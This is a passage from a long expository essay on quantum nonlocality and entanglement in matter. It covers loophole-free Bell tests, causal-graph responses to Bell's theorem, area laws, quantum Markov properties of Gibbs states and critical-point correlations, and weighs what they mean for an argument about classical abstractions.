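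In *A strong loophole-free test of local realism*, Shalm, Meyer-Scott and colleagues (2015) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) counted the trials that gave any of the four results in the inequality. In their strongest analysis, 6,378 of the 12,127 such trials were double clicks at the first pair of settings. If all settings are equally likely, a local theory allows these double clicks to make up at most half of the counted trials on average.

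Storz, Schär and colleagues (2023), in *Loophole-free Bell inequality violation with superconducting circuits*, entangled two electrical circuits in Zurich. A 30-metre aluminium waveguide, cooled to within 0.05 degrees of absolute zero, carried a microwave photon from one circuit to the other. Each trial took 107.4 nanoseconds, slightly less than the 109.5 nanoseconds light needs to travel the 32.8 metres between the relevant points. S was only 2.0747 ± 0.0033, but because they ran more than a million trials, that is 22 standard deviations above 2.

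| Test | Separation | Measured value | Local limit | Probability under a local theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delft, 2015 | 1,280 m | S = 2.42 | 2 | 0.039 |
| Vienna, 2015 | 58 m | Excess of 7.27 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | At most 3.74 × 10⁻³¹ |
| NIST, 2015 | Separate laboratories in one building | 6,378 of 12,127 | About half | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, allowing for slightly predictable settings |
| Zurich, 2023 | 32.8 m | S = 2.0747 | 2 | Less than 10⁻¹⁰⁸ |

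*Event-Ready Bell Test Using Entangled Atoms Simultaneously Closing Detection and Locality Loopholes* (2016) reports a further violation with atoms 398 metres apart.

No experiment can fully exclude an influence on both the particles and the settings, because the pasts of any two devices overlap, but experimenters have tried to make such an influence implausible. Shalm's group combined its random bits with the digits of π and data from films such as *Back to the Future*. *The road of quantum entanglement* (2026) describes a November 2016 experiment in which about 100,000 volunteers supplied the settings. Other experimenters have chosen the settings using the colours of incoming starlight. According to *The future of secure communications* (2025), one such test closed all the main loopholes using light emitted 11 years earlier. *The deep space quantum link* mentions another that used light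 from two quasars, emitted when the universe was half and a tenth of its present age, respectively.

### Why the correlations can't carry a message

At the settings a = 0 and b = 0, quantum mechanics predicts that both outcomes are +1 with probability 0.427 and both −1 with the same probability. Each of the two mixed results has probability 0.073. At a = 1 and b = 1, each mixed result has probability 0.427 and each matching result has probability 0.073. In either case, the probability that x is +1 is 0.427 + 0.073 = 0.5.

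Someone at the left station therefore sees a fair coin whatever the right station does. The general condition is

P(x | a, b) = P(x | a)

and the same for y with the roles reversed. Physicists call it no-signalling. It holds for every entangled state and every choice of measurements, because operators at separate stations commute. The correlation appears only when someone brings the two records together, which takes at least as long as light needs to make the journey.

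Bell's theorem threatens the claim that a region of spacetime can always screen off what happens on one side of it from what happens on the other, but not the claim that usable influence spreads at a finite speed.

### What the abstraction argument loses

For one fixed pair of settings, say a = 0 and b = 0, the outcomes x and y have an ordinary joint distribution, with a correlation of 0.71 and about 0.4 bits of mutual information. A classical common cause easily accounts for this. The source could flip a fair coin for each pair of particles, and each outcome could copy the coin with an 8% chance of error. The coin is then a mediator, and x itself is trivially one too.

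The same trick works for each of the other three pairs of settings, with one station giving the opposite of the coin at a = 1 and b = 1. But no single mediator that the particles carry from the source can work for all four pairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that separate common causes for separate correlations are much easier to find than a single common cause for all of them. The early no-go proofs assumed a single one. In the CHSH experiment the particles leave before anyone has chosen the settings, so a λ that is independent of the settings has to work for every choice.

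Wentworth and Lorell's theorems still hold at any fixed settings, because they concern two reasoners who agree on one distribution. When both stations measure along the same direction, x always equals y, and their common value is an exact one-bit natural latent. At the CHSH angles there is no exact natural latent, but only for the same reason as in the party game with one noisy word.

The theorems also hold when the settings vary, provided the settings are counted among the observables. The left observable is then (a, x), the right one is (b, y), and the two have an ordinary joint distribution. But Wood and Spekkens's proof implies that if the settings are independent of each other, any mediator that screens off (a, x) from (b, y) must carry information about at least one setting. The pair (a, x) meets this condition because it contains the setting a, but a classical state that existed before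 the settings were chosen and had no connection with them does not.

A reasoner can't avoid this problem by treating x₀, x₁, y₀ and y₁ as four observables and looking for a natural latent over all of them, because no joint distribution of the four fits the measured correlations between pairs.

Bell's theorem mainly undermines Wentworth's picture of the universe as a classical causal graph with local arrows. In such a graph, a full description of a thick enough slice across the past of the left measurement would make the right station irrelevant to predicting x. Bell used this condition as his definition of local causality. But if the quantum state is the fullest description there is, x and y still share 0.4 bits of information given everything about the slice. Adding classical variables could reduce that number, but no set of them that is independent of the settings could bring it to zero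 for all four pairs.

A closed surface that also includes the left station's final state works better as a blanket, since it contains the written record of a and x. The Telephone Theorem assumes a chain of blankets, so it still applies wherever records like these form such a chain. But local physics no longer guarantees classical blankets everywhere. How often that matters for ordinary objects depends on how much entanglement survives in bulk matter.

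### Keeping a classical graph by fine-tuning

Wood and Spekkens asked whether some other classical causal graph could fit the data. In every such experiment, the settings are independent of each other, and each outcome is independent of the distant setting once the local setting is known. Wood and Spekkens assumed that these independences come from the shape of the graph and not from influences that happen to cancel exactly.

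Under that assumption, no arrow or hidden common cause can join a to b, a to y, or b to x. An arrow from x to y is also impossible, because x depends on a, so y would then depend on a too. The only link left between the outcomes is a hidden common cause, and a graph with just that link obeys the CHSH inequality. Since the data violate the inequality, every classical causal graph that reproduces them must be fine-tuned, meaning that its arrows allow signals that cancel only because its probabilities have exact values.

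The earlier example of influence without information, with the distant bit and the fair coin, is fine-tuned in this sense. If the coin landed heads 51% of the time, the influence could carry a signal.

The result also bears on how a mind might learn a causal graph from data. Standard algorithms for causal discovery use only the pattern of independences. Wood and Spekkens found that these algorithms can't distinguish the CHSH experiment from the harmless one with vertical and horizontal settings, and that one of them favours a local common cause for both. An algorithm must also use the strength of the correlations to detect that a local common cause can't explain the CHSH experiment.

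Three well-known proposals keep a classical graph and accept the fine-tuning. Pilot-wave theory, which Louis de Broglie began in 1927 and David Bohm completed in 1952, gives every particle a definite position and lets the quantum state guide it. In a Bell experiment, the setting at the station that measures first instantly affects the outcome at the other. "First" is defined by a preferred frame of reference that no experiment can detect. Because entangled particles remain directly linked at any distance, pilot-wave theory gives up the local graph altogether. Limiting the influence to a finite speed above that of light doesn't help, because it would make faster-than-light signals possible, according to a proof by Bancal and colleagues that Wood and Spekkens cite.

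Antony Valentini has suggested a physical reason for the fine-tuning. In his version of the theory, particles can start with any distribution of positions and settle into the one that hides the influences, much as a gas settles into equilibrium. The explanation is respectable, but it predicts that any matter that had not quite settled could be used to send signals faster than light, and many physicists dislike that prediction.

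Superdeterminism keeps every causal arrow local but gives up measurement independence. Something in the past influences both the particles and the measurement settings, so λ is correlated with the settings. (Palmer's estimate of the effect of a butterfly in Andromeda on air molecules comes from a defence of this idea.) This preserves the locality premise in its original classical form, but the shared influence would have to coordinate electrons in a diamond with random number generators, old films, 100,000 volunteers and light from quasars on opposite sides of the sky, without ever producing a visible correlation between a setting and the distant outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that measurement independence can't be tested directly, since it refers to a hidden variable, so the experiments don't strictly refute Reichenbach's principle.

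In retrocausal theories, the settings influence λ backwards in time. The influence travels back from one station to the source and then forward to the other, so it never leaves the light cones. Wheeler and Feynman's theory is similar in that charges respond partly to the future. The edges of the graph stay local in spacetime, but a description of the present no longer screens off the past from the future. Wood and Spekkens find that retrocausal theories need the same fine-tuning, at least in versions without causal loops. They also doubt that the route through the past makes much difference, because the graph still contains a chain of influence from one setting to the distant outcome.

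### Changing what the nodes are

Other responses give up the assumption that the graph consists of classical variables with one definite value each. In the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, both outcomes of a measurement occur, in different branches of the quantum state. The CHSH derivation assumes that every trial has a single x and a single y, so it does not apply. Each station becomes entangled with its own particle, and the branches pair up as the records come together. All of these interactions are local, and no hidden influences are needed. But the joint state of two distant regions contains more than their separate states, and supporters have to explain what a probability of 0.85 means if every outcome occurs.

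Quantum causal models keep the local graph more explicitly. One might think that the entangled state is simply the common cause. Wood and Spekkens explain why this fails in a classical model. The state is the same in every trial, and a variable that never varies can't correlate anything. In a quantum causal model, the common cause is instead the pair of particles as a quantum system. The classical formula

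P(x, y | a, b) = sum over λ of P(λ) · P(x | a, λ) · P(y | b, λ)

becomes

P(x, y | a, b) = Tr[ρ · (Eₓ ⊗ F_y)]

Here ρ is the joint quantum state. The operator Eₓ represents outcome x and depends only on the setting a, while F_y represents outcome y and depends only on b. Tr, the trace, turns the product into a probability. The two stations still contribute separate factors, but ρ has replaced the distribution over λ. An entangled ρ isn't a probabilistic mixture of product states, in which each station's system has its own state.

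No-signalling now follows from the graph without fine-tuning. The operators F_y for the two outcomes add up to the identity whatever the value of b, so summing over y removes b from the formula.

*Quantum common causes and quantum causal models* (2016) develops a quantum version of Reichenbach's principle, which reduces to the original in the classical limit, and extends it to causal graphs of any shape. *Quantum causal models via QBism* (2018) separates the principle's claim that correlated things must have some causal connection, which physicists widely accept for quantum systems, from its claim that the common cause must make the probabilities factorise, which is controversial. *Reality, Causality, and Quantum Theory* (2019) explains why few would abandon the first claim as well. Without some commitment to it, nobody could use the absence of a mechanism linking two experiments to conclude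 that they are independent.

The choice among these responses remains open. Gill, Helland and Jongejan agree on the mathematics and the experimental record but disagree about what they imply. Gill accepts irreducible, nonlocal randomness. Helland thinks quantum theory describes what observers can know, and Jongejan proposes hidden variables whose joint distribution depends on both measurement settings.

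Quantum causal models seem to offer the abstraction argument the best trade-off, because they preserve the local edges that supply the layers between distant regions. Some of the mathematics also carries over. Mutual information has a quantum version, and processing only one of two systems can never increase it. But the Telephone Theorem's summary is a list of probabilities for one layer given the value of another, and a quantum layer has no single value to condition on. Natural latents also require a variable that separate parts of the world can each reveal, but an unknown quantum state can't be copied. The summary and natural latents would both need new definitions before they could apply to the quantum graph itself.

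## How far entanglement extends in ordinary matter

Entanglement is common between neighbouring particles, although distant electrons like those in the Delft experiment are very hard to entangle. The two electrons in a typical chemical bond form a singlet, an entangled state in which their spins are always opposite when measured along the same direction. A classical graph can describe a rock only if such entanglement stays short-ranged or does not affect the variables people use for rocks.

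### Energy gaps and fading correlations

At absolute zero a system is in its ground state, the state of lowest energy. The energy gap is the extra energy of the next state up. Physicists call a system gapped if the gap stays above some fixed positive value however large the system grows.

A row of equal masses shows what a gap does. One spring ties each mass to its own site and would make it vibrate at frequency ω₀ by itself. Other springs, whose strength is set by a frequency Ω, join neighbouring masses. A wave that advances by an angle k from one mass to the next has frequency

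ω(k)² = ω₀² + 4Ω² sin²(k/2)

The lowest possible frequency is ω₀, so the gap is ħω₀. In the ground state, the correlation between the positions of two masses falls exponentially with distance, with a correlation length of 1/(2 arsinh(ω₀/2Ω)) sites. This is about one site if ω₀ = Ω and about 100 sites if ω₀ = Ω/100. Without the springs tying the masses to their sites, the gap closes and the correlation no longer falls exponentially. *Correlations, spectral gap, and entanglement in harmonic quantum systems on generic lattices* proves that correlations between locally coupled oscillators decay exponentially if and only if there is a gap.

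For quantum systems, a gap still guarantees exponential decay if interactions are local and the ground state is unique. Hastings and Koma proved this in *Spectral Gap and Exponential Decay of Correlations* (2006), at about the same time as Bruno Nachtergaele and Robert Sims. The proof combines the gap with the Lieb–Robinson speed limit. Let A and B be operators a distance r apart, with their averages subtracted, and let Δ be the gap in units where ħ = 1. As t varies, the average of A(t)B contains only frequencies of at least Δ, and the average of BA(t) only frequencies of at most −Δ. A filter that keeps one sign of frequency can therefore extract the correlation between A and B from the commutator [A(t), B].

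If the filter weights times by e^(−t²/T²), it separates the two signs with an error of about e^(−Δ²T²/4). The commutator is negligible until t = r/v, where v is the Lieb–Robinson velocity, and by then the weight has dropped to e^(−r²/v²T²). Setting T² = 2r/(vΔ) makes both errors e^(−rΔ/2v), so the correlation length is at most about 2v/Δ. For a chain with neighbour couplings of strength h, v is about 11h, so a gap of h limits the correlation length to roughly 22 sites.

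Real solids only partly meet the conditions. Electrons have a large energy gap in diamond but none in a metal. No crystal has a gap once its vibrations are included, because sound waves of very long wavelength take almost no energy to excite.

### Entanglement can stop before correlation does

Suppose two spins are in a singlet with probability p and are otherwise completely random. If someone measures both along the same direction, the correlation between the outcomes is −p. The spins are entangled only if p is greater than 1/3. So if p falls as e^(−r/10), where r is the distance between the spins in sites, spins 11 or more sites apart are not entangled, although their correlation never reaches zero.

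*Entanglement Sudden Death in Gapped Ground States* (Ferydouni, Jackson and Scalet, 2026) proves that any two finite regions in a translation-invariant gapped ground state with finite-range interactions are unentangled once they are far enough apart. It shows that two regions are unentangled if their joint state is close enough to the product of their separate states. For two spins that are each completely random, a difference of up to 1/8 is close enough. Correlations decay exponentially with distance, but the threshold stays fixed, so the difference eventually drops below it as the regions move apart.

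The distance at which entanglement ends can depend on the size of the regions. For two regions of N completely random spins each, the threshold is 2^(−3N), so this method rules out entanglement only beyond a distance proportional to N. In one dimension, Ferydouni and colleagues find that a single distance is enough for regions of every size only in matrix product states, whose entanglement across any cut is strictly limited. In one such state, the ground state of the AKLT chain (a standard model of a magnet), two regions are no longer entangled once a single spin separates them.

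### The area law still allows enormous summaries

Decaying correlations don't directly show how entangled a region is with its immediate surroundings. When the whole system is in a pure state, such as a unique ground state, physicists measure this entanglement by the region's entropy. According to *Mutual entropy and thermal area law in C\*-algebraic quantum lattice systems* (2025), the mutual information between the region and the rest of the system is then twice that entropy. For example, each spin of a singlet has one bit of entropy, although the pair has none, so the two spins share two bits of mutual information, whereas two classical coins can share at most one.

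In a typical quantum state, a region's entropy is proportional to its volume. An area law holds when the entropy is at most proportional to the size of the region's boundary. In 2007 Matthew Hastings proved such a law for every gapped chain with local interactions. Physicists have since extended it to chains with long-range interactions that decay fast enough and to many systems of bosons (Kuwahara, 2026, *The Rényi area law conjecture is false below α=1 in high dimensions*).

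The two-dimensional case is much harder. An internal OpenAI model has produced a proposed proof for local systems with a gap, released alongside OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* on 6 October 2026. In three dimensions, the proofs that Kuwahara lists need more than a gap. One sufficient condition is that the system can change gradually into an unentangled one without the gap closing.

Whether a gapped system obeys an area law depends on the layout of its interactions as well as their number. Dorit Aharonov and colleagues proved in 2014 that a gap does not guarantee an area law when the interaction graph need not be a lattice, as *Spectral Small-Incremental-Entangling* (2025) notes.

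Whether a system obeys the area law can also depend on which entropy is used. Kuwahara constructs gapped systems in two or more dimensions that obey the law for ordinary entropy but violate it for certain Rényi entropies, which give more weight to improbable components. Suppose, for example, that two halves of a system are in a superposition of sharing 1,000 singlets, with probability 10⁻³⁰, and being unentangled. The singlets add only about 10⁻²⁷ bits to the ordinary entropy, but the Rényi entropy of order ½ is about 900 bits. An observer who tolerates tiny errors can ignore the singlets, so ordinary entropy is the better measure for the abstraction argument.

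An area law is still a weak limit on summaries. A cube with 10⁸ atoms along each edge has about 6 × 10¹⁶ atoms on its surface. If each surface atom contributes one bit of entropy, the cube shares 1.2 × 10¹⁷ bits with its surroundings. That is millions of times less than a volume law would allow, but it is about 15 million gigabytes. In a gapped state most of this information concerns atoms just outside the surface, so the summary for distant regions can be much smaller, though the area law alone doesn't show that it is.

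An area law can also hold without a gap. In 1993 Mark Srednicki calculated the entropy of a ball of radius R in the vacuum of a massless field, using a lattice of spacing a, and found about 0.3(R/a)² nats. In a metal at absolute zero, the entropy of the electrons in a block of width L grows as L² log L, slightly faster than the block's surface area.

Quantum fields fill the space between objects, and they are correlated across distance even in a vacuum. The correlations of a massive field decay exponentially, over about 4 × 10⁻¹³ metres for electrons, while those of the electromagnetic field decay more slowly, as a power of distance. Stephen Summers and Reinhard Werner showed in 1985 that vacuum correlations can in principle violate a Bell inequality. So even empty space is not strictly a classical graph, although these correlations are far too faint to affect the description of a rock.

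### Warm matter obeys a simpler area law

Ordinary objects are far above absolute zero, and heat adds classical randomness to their parts, so a region's entropy no longer measures its entanglement. The area law for warm matter therefore concerns mutual information. Michael Wolf and colleagues proved a version in 2008 for every temperature above zero, as cited in *Clustering of conditional mutual information for quantum Gibbs states* (Kuwahara, Kato and Brandão, 2019).

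Its proof needs only the fact that thermal equilibrium minimises the free energy, which is the average energy minus kT times the entropy. Let ρ be the equilibrium state of a region A and its surroundings B. Compare it with ρ_A ⊗ ρ_B, in which A and B keep their own states but lose all correlation with each other. Removing the correlation raises the entropy by I(A:B). It must also raise the energy by at least kT · I(A:B), because otherwise the uncorrelated state would have the lower free energy. The energy terms inside A and inside B have the same averages in both states, so the increase can come only from terms that cross the boundary. With entropy in nats,

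I(A:B) ≤ 2 · (total strength of interactions across the boundary) / kT

If the interactions across the cube's surface have a strength of kT per surface atom, the limit is about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ bits. For forces whose energy falls as 1/r, the total interaction strength between a cube and surroundings of similar size grows as the fifth power of the cube's width. This is faster than the volume grows, so the limit becomes useless for large cubes.

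### Quantum screening off

The proof that a separating region B screens off A from C in a classical Gibbs distribution splits e^(−E/kT) into one factor for each side. In quantum mechanics the energy terms are operators, and the exponential of a sum splits in this way only if the terms commute. A quantum region also has no single value to condition on. One can still define a conditional mutual information from the entropies of the combined regions:

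I(A:C | B) = S(AB) + S(BC) − S(B) − S(ABC)

If the conditional mutual information is zero, someone who lost A could restore the whole state by an operation on B alone. If it is small, the restoration is nearly perfect. At a millionth of a bit, the probability of any measurement outcome on the restored state would be within about 0.001 of its original value.

Chen and Rouzé (2025), in *Quantum Gibbs states are locally Markovian*, proved that the conditional mutual information decays exponentially with the distance between A and C at every temperature above zero. The result holds when each energy term overlaps only a limited number of others and A, B and C together make up the whole system. In their proof, they replace A with random noise, then apply a process that imitates contact between A and a heat bath. Running this process for a long random time restores the equilibrium state, and the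 process depends almost entirely on what is near A.

The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of sites in the smaller of A and C. Yang replaced the number of sites with the number of links across the boundary, a result that GPT-6 Astra Pro found. For high temperatures, Kim, Yang and Lee (2026), in *High-temperature Gibbs states are uniformly Markovian and trivial*, made the factor proportional to the size of the boundary.

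These factors matter a great deal for large objects. If the atoms in the earlier cube are a quarter of a nanometre apart, the cube is 2.5 centimetres wide. For this cube, the table gives the thickness of the buffer B at which each bound begins to be useful, with all the unknown constants in the first two bounds set to 1. The entry for the third bound applies to two-state spins that interact only with their neighbours.

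| Result | Temperature | Regions allowed | Thickness of the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Rouzé | Any above zero | A, B and C make up the whole system | About ten light days |
| Yang | Any above zero | A, B and C make up the whole system | About 15,000 kilometres |
| Kim and colleagues | High | Any three separate regions | About 11 nanometres |

The first two are limits of the proofs, and the real distances may be much shorter. But they mean that outside the high-temperature range, no existing theorem of this kind shows that a thin layer screens off a centimetre-sized object. (Chains are an exception, because their boundaries don't grow.)

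The known bounds are more useful for small regions. Kuwahara (2024), in *Clustering of conditional mutual information and quantum Markov structure at arbitrary temperatures*, proved that the conditional mutual information between two small regions, given everything else, decays over a distance that grows only as a power of 1/T, where T is the temperature. This distance stays finite even at a critical point, where ordinary correlations can extend without limit. Half of this conditional mutual information is an upper limit on squashed entanglement, a measure that is zero only for unentangled states. Two small, distant regions can therefore be strongly correlated at a critical point while having almost no entanglement with each other.

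### Forces that fall off too slowly

Yang also covers interactions that weaken as 1/r^ζ, if ζ is greater than the number of dimensions D and each site has a limited number of states. If ζ is greater than 2D, the bound falls as a power of the distance between A and C. Between D and 2D it falls only as a power of the logarithm of that distance. In three dimensions this gives:

| Interaction | ζ | How the bound falls with distance r |
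|---|---|---|
| Van der Waals force over long distances, weakened by the delay of light | 7 | As r^(−0.59) |
| Van der Waals force over short distances | 6 | As (log r)^(−5), times a slowly growing factor |
| Force between dipoles | 3 | No bound |
| Unscreened Coulomb force and gravity | 1 | No bound |

Logarithmic decay is very slow. If r increases from ten sites to ten billion, the bound for ζ = 6 drops by a factor of only about 16,000.

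Charge screening can give the effective forces between charges a short range, so the failure for Coulomb forces may matter less in practice. Gravity is not screened, but it is an extremely weak source of entanglement between atoms. The gravitational energy of two neighbouring carbon atoms is about 10⁻³² times kT at room temperature. The lack of a theorem for gravity is not evidence that gravity entangles everyday objects.

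### Topological order

Short-range correlations don't guarantee screening off when B leaves out part of the system. The standard counterexample is Alexei Kitaev's toric code. Its ground state is a superposition of all patterns of closed loops on a grid. Because the loops have no ends, they cross any ring an even number of times.

Suppose a wide ring is cut into four pieces, where A and C are two opposite pieces and B is the other two. If you know how many crossings B contains and whether A contains an odd number, you can work out whether C contains an odd number, however large the ring is. Another rule of the same kind adds a second bit, so I(A:C | B) is two bits at any distance between A and C. Physicists call such a pattern topological order because it depends on how regions connect rather than how far apart they are.

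B screens off A from C if it also includes the hole in the ring and everything outside the ring. The counterexample is therefore consistent with the theorems of Chen and Rouzé and Yang, which require A, B and C to make up the whole system, but real observers always leave part of the system out. Kuwahara and colleagues point out that topological order can survive at positive temperatures in four dimensions. In laboratories, it occurs in fractional quantum Hall liquids, thin layers of electrons in a strong magnetic field near absolute zero.

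### When heat removes entanglement altogether

Kim and colleagues avoid these exceptions by assuming a high enough temperature. Their proof, which GPT-6 Astra found under their guidance, gives each spin a classical label, which is one of six directions (up or down along three axes). They then try to write the whole quantum state as a random mixture of labelled spins.

For example, if a single spin's average value along the vertical is 0.2, the method gives a mixture with probability 0.27 for up, 0.07 for down and 0.17 for each of the four horizontal directions. If the average is 0.5, the formula gives down a negative probability, −0.08, so the result isn't a real mixture. Kim and colleagues prove that at high temperatures all the probabilities stay positive for systems of any size, even when the operators don't commute.

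The equilibrium state is then completely unentangled. It is also close to what the abstraction argument requires, because the labels follow a classical Gibbs distribution whose interactions decay rapidly with distance. Given the labels, the outcomes of measurements on different spins are independent for any choice of settings, so the labels are an exact classical mediator and the state cannot violate a Bell inequality.

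The required temperatures are very high, however. For two-state spins that interact in pairs, the proof requires kT to be about 2,900 times the total interaction strength at each site for mutual information to decay, and about 100,000 times for conditional mutual information to decay. Other proofs of separability work at lower temperatures. At room temperature, kT is about 0.025 electronvolts. Nuclear spins in a solid interact with energies of around 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts, so they easily meet these conditions. Chemical bonds have energies of several electronvolts, so room temperature is extremely low for the bonding electrons in a rock.

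The theorem also applies only if each site has a limited number of states. Any number of bosons can occupy a site, and Kim and colleagues cite boson models that stay ordered at arbitrarily high temperatures.

### Entanglement has to be shared out

Any number of people can know the result of one coin flip, but entanglement can't be shared so freely, a restriction known as monogamy. If two spins form a perfect singlet, their joint state is pure, so neither can be correlated at all with a third.

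Squashed entanglement makes the limit precise. It is half the smallest value of I(A:B | E) over every additional system E that could accompany A and B. For two partners B₁ and B₂, the chain rule for information gives

I(A:B₁B₂ | E) = I(A:B₁ | E) + I(A:B₂ | B₁E)

Half of each term on the right is at least the squashed entanglement between A and the corresponding partner. A's entanglements with the two partners therefore add up to no more than its entanglement with both together, which is at most one bit for a two-state spin. The same limit holds for any number of partners, so a spin with a million partners has on average at most a millionth of a bit of entanglement with each.

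Fernando Brandão and Aram Harrow used a related argument in 2013 to show when mean-field descriptions are accurate. Suppose that every particle in a graph has D neighbours and d possible states. Whatever the overall quantum state, there is an unentangled state that gives nearly the same description of neighbouring pairs. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average difference is at most

12 · (d² ln d / D)^(1/3)

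The idea is to measure a few randomly chosen particles. Each particle can share only limited information with the others, so after enough measurements most of the remaining pairs are almost independent. The measurement results then act as a common classical cause.

In a simple cubic lattice of two-state spins, each spin has D = 6 neighbours and the bound is about 9, which is too large to be useful. With a million neighbours, it drops to 0.17. The bound complements the results on local interactions because it works best in dense graphs, where thin blankets don't exist. It also suggests why an average gravitational field can be a good description when many weak pulls act on each particle.

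But the theorem concerns pairs. In a GHZ state, the superposition of "all spins up" and "all spins down", any two spins look like a pair of classical coins that always agree. Detecting the entanglement requires examining all the spins together. Kuwahara and colleagues use this state to show how much can depend on one omitted part. I(A:C | B) is one bit if A, B and C together contain all the spins, but zero if a single spin is left out.

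### The environment keeps copies of some facts

Losing track of one part in this way is the basis of decoherence, in which a system's contact with its environment hides its quantum interference. If an object is in a superposition of two nearby positions, each photon that bounces off it ends up in a slightly different state depending on the position. If the two photon states have an overlap of 0.999, ten thousand photons multiply the interference visible in the object alone by 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005. A 5-centimetre object in full sunlight reflects that many visible photons in about two femtoseconds.

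The superposition still exists, but it now extends over the object and all the photons. Anyone who can't collect every photon sees an ordinary mixture of positions. The photons also carry many records of the position, so observers can look at different photons and agree on where the object is. Wojciech Zurek named this spread of records quantum Darwinism.

In 2015 Brandão, Marco Piani and Paweł Horodecki proved that part of this picture holds for any interaction at all. Let an object with d possible states interact with an environment of n fragments. There is then a single measurement on the object such that nearly every fragment contains only information about its result. If one ignores a fraction δ of the fragments, the error for each of the others is at most

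(27 · ln 2 · d⁶ · log₂ d / nδ³)^(1/3)

For an object with two states, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 for all but 1% of the fragments requires about 1.2 × 10¹² fragments. If each photon counts as one fragment, the sunlit object reflects that many in a quarter of a microsecond. With a thousand states, reflecting enough photons would take about 1,200 years. The guarantee is useful for a few coarse properties of an object, but not for its complete quantum state.

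This is the closest quantum counterpart so far to the claim that different observers share the same concepts. Almost no two observers can learn incompatible facts about the object, such as its spin along two different axes. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that they learn anything. Most fragments may contain no record, or one too faint to read, whereas a natural latent must be recoverable from each part. The theorem also doesn't identify which measurement the environment favours. For everyday objects the favoured property is usually position, because forces and scattered light depend on where things are.

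### How classical a large object is

No single theorem shows that a classical graph describes a rock. The results for gapped ground states don't account for heat or sound, and the proof that all entanglement vanishes applies only at temperatures where no rock could exist. A rock also usually isn't in complete equilibrium. In the settings the theorems cover, however, entanglement between small, separate regions falls off quickly with distance. Touching pieces of a rock remain entangled across their common surface, so a classical graph of individual electrons would be wrong.

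The case is much stronger if the nodes are coarse properties such as the positions, shapes and temperatures of visible pieces. Air and light constantly pick up information about many of these properties, and observers can't in practice collect it all and reverse the process. So the classical graph depends partly on what observers leave out, as the loss of detail in a gas does.

Size alone does not make an object classical. In 2000 a group at Stony Brook put a superconducting ring into a superposition of two opposite currents, each of a few microamperes. In 2020 physicists at LIGO detected quantum correlations between laser light and 40-kilogram mirrors at room temperature. In Zurich, entangled circuits connected by a 30-metre waveguide violated a Bell inequality.

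Some large quantum effects don't require a quantum graph. In superfluid helium, vast numbers of atoms flow in a coordinated pattern, but two classical quantities at each point, a density and a phase, describe much of their large-scale behaviour. But the important properties of fractional quantum Hall liquids and quantum computer processors lie in entanglement among many parts, and engineers work to stop the environment from recording those properties. While that isolation lasts, the nodes have to be quantum systems, because a list of classical values for the separate parts would omit those properties.

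## Correlations that fade slowly at critical points and in language

Entanglement in ordinary matter rarely extends far, but classical correlations can, even when only neighbours interact. The best-understood case is a magnet at its critical point, the temperature below which it becomes ordered. Correlations in written text also fade slowly, and text is a harder case for the abstraction argument than the magnet.

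### A magnet at its critical point

The Ising chain becomes fully ordered only at zero temperature, but on a two-dimensional square grid the Ising model has a critical point at a positive temperature, where J/kT is about 0.44. Below that temperature, most spins point the same way. Above it, the spins form patches of aligned spins, and the correlation length is roughly the size of the largest patches. Lars Onsager's exact solution gives a correlation length of about 6 steps when the magnet is 10% above its critical temperature, 57 steps at 1% above and 570 at 0.1% above.

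At the critical point, there are patches of every size and no correlation length exists. *Connection probabilities and RSW-type bounds for the FK Ising model* (2009) proves that the correlation there between two spins r steps apart lies between two fixed multiples of r^(−1/4). *Universal role of correlation entropy in critical phenomena* gives the constant in front of this factor as about 0.645. At 100 steps the factor is 0.32, so the correlation is about 0.2, compared with about 10⁻¹² in the chain at J/kT = 1.

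The critical pattern also appears slightly away from the critical temperature. According to *Fifty Years of the Exact Solution of the Two-Dimensional Ising Model*, Patashinskii and Pokrovsky proposed in 1965 that the correlation is r^(−1/4) times a function of r/ξ, where ξ is the correlation length. An observer who sees only a patch much smaller than ξ therefore can't tell that the magnet isn't exactly critical.

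Distant boundaries also affect individual spins. If every spin on the edge of a large square points up, the average value of the central spin falls only as m^(−1/8), where m is the distance to the edge. Moving the edge from 100 to a million steps away weakens its effect by a factor of about three.

At the critical point, correlations no longer fade rapidly, but the locality premise still holds and screening off remains exact, as it does for any classical Gibbs distribution with local energies. If you know every spin in one full column of the grid, also knowing the spins on the left doesn't help you predict those on the right. Correlations reach further in a grid than in a chain because a chain has only one path between two spins, while the number of paths in a grid grows exponentially with the distance between them. At the critical point, this growth roughly offsets the weakening of the correlation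 along each path.

### Why a few quantities dominate at long distance

The renormalization group is a method for working out how the description of a system changes with scale. One version divides the grid into blocks b spins wide and replaces each block with a single variable, its average spin. (These block variables can interact beyond their nearest neighbours even if the original spins don't.) At the critical point, the blocks have the same long-distance statistics as the original spins, apart from an overall factor, because there is no correlation length that would reveal the change of scale. Increasing the distance b times must therefore reduce the correlation C by the same factor wherever one starts:

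C(br) = b^(−2Δ) · C(r)

This rule requires C(r) to be proportional to a power of distance, r^(−2Δ), rather than an exponential. Each local quantity has its own Δ, called its scaling dimension. For a single spin, Δ is 1/8, which gives r^(−1/4). For the local energy, which measures whether neighbouring spins agree, Δ is 1, which gives r^(−2). Between 1 step and 100 steps, correlations between spins fall by a factor of about three and correlations between local energies by a factor of 10,000. Correlations between all other independent local quantities fall faster still.

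The average spin of a 100-by-100 block in a large critical magnet typically differs from zero by about 0.5. If the spins were independent, it would differ by about 0.01.

The same reasoning shows which microscopic details matter on large scales. Each doubling of the block width multiplies the effect of a weak magnetic field by about 3.7 and the effect of a small departure from the critical temperature by 2. The effects of most other changes to the interactions shrink with each doubling, and physicists call these changes irrelevant. This is why materials with very different atoms can behave alike near their critical points, and it is among the best evidence that large-scale behaviour can depend on only a few numbers.

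Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, asked whether information theory would pick out the same quantities. They considered a critical system on a long cylinder and marked off a region V, a buffer next to it, and an environment E beyond the buffer. They then looked for the best lossy summary H of the region, which minimises

I(V; H) − κ · I(H; E)

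The first term measures how much information the summary keeps, and the second rewards information about the environment. When κ is small, the best summary keeps nothing, and as κ passes a series of thresholds, it gains features one by one.

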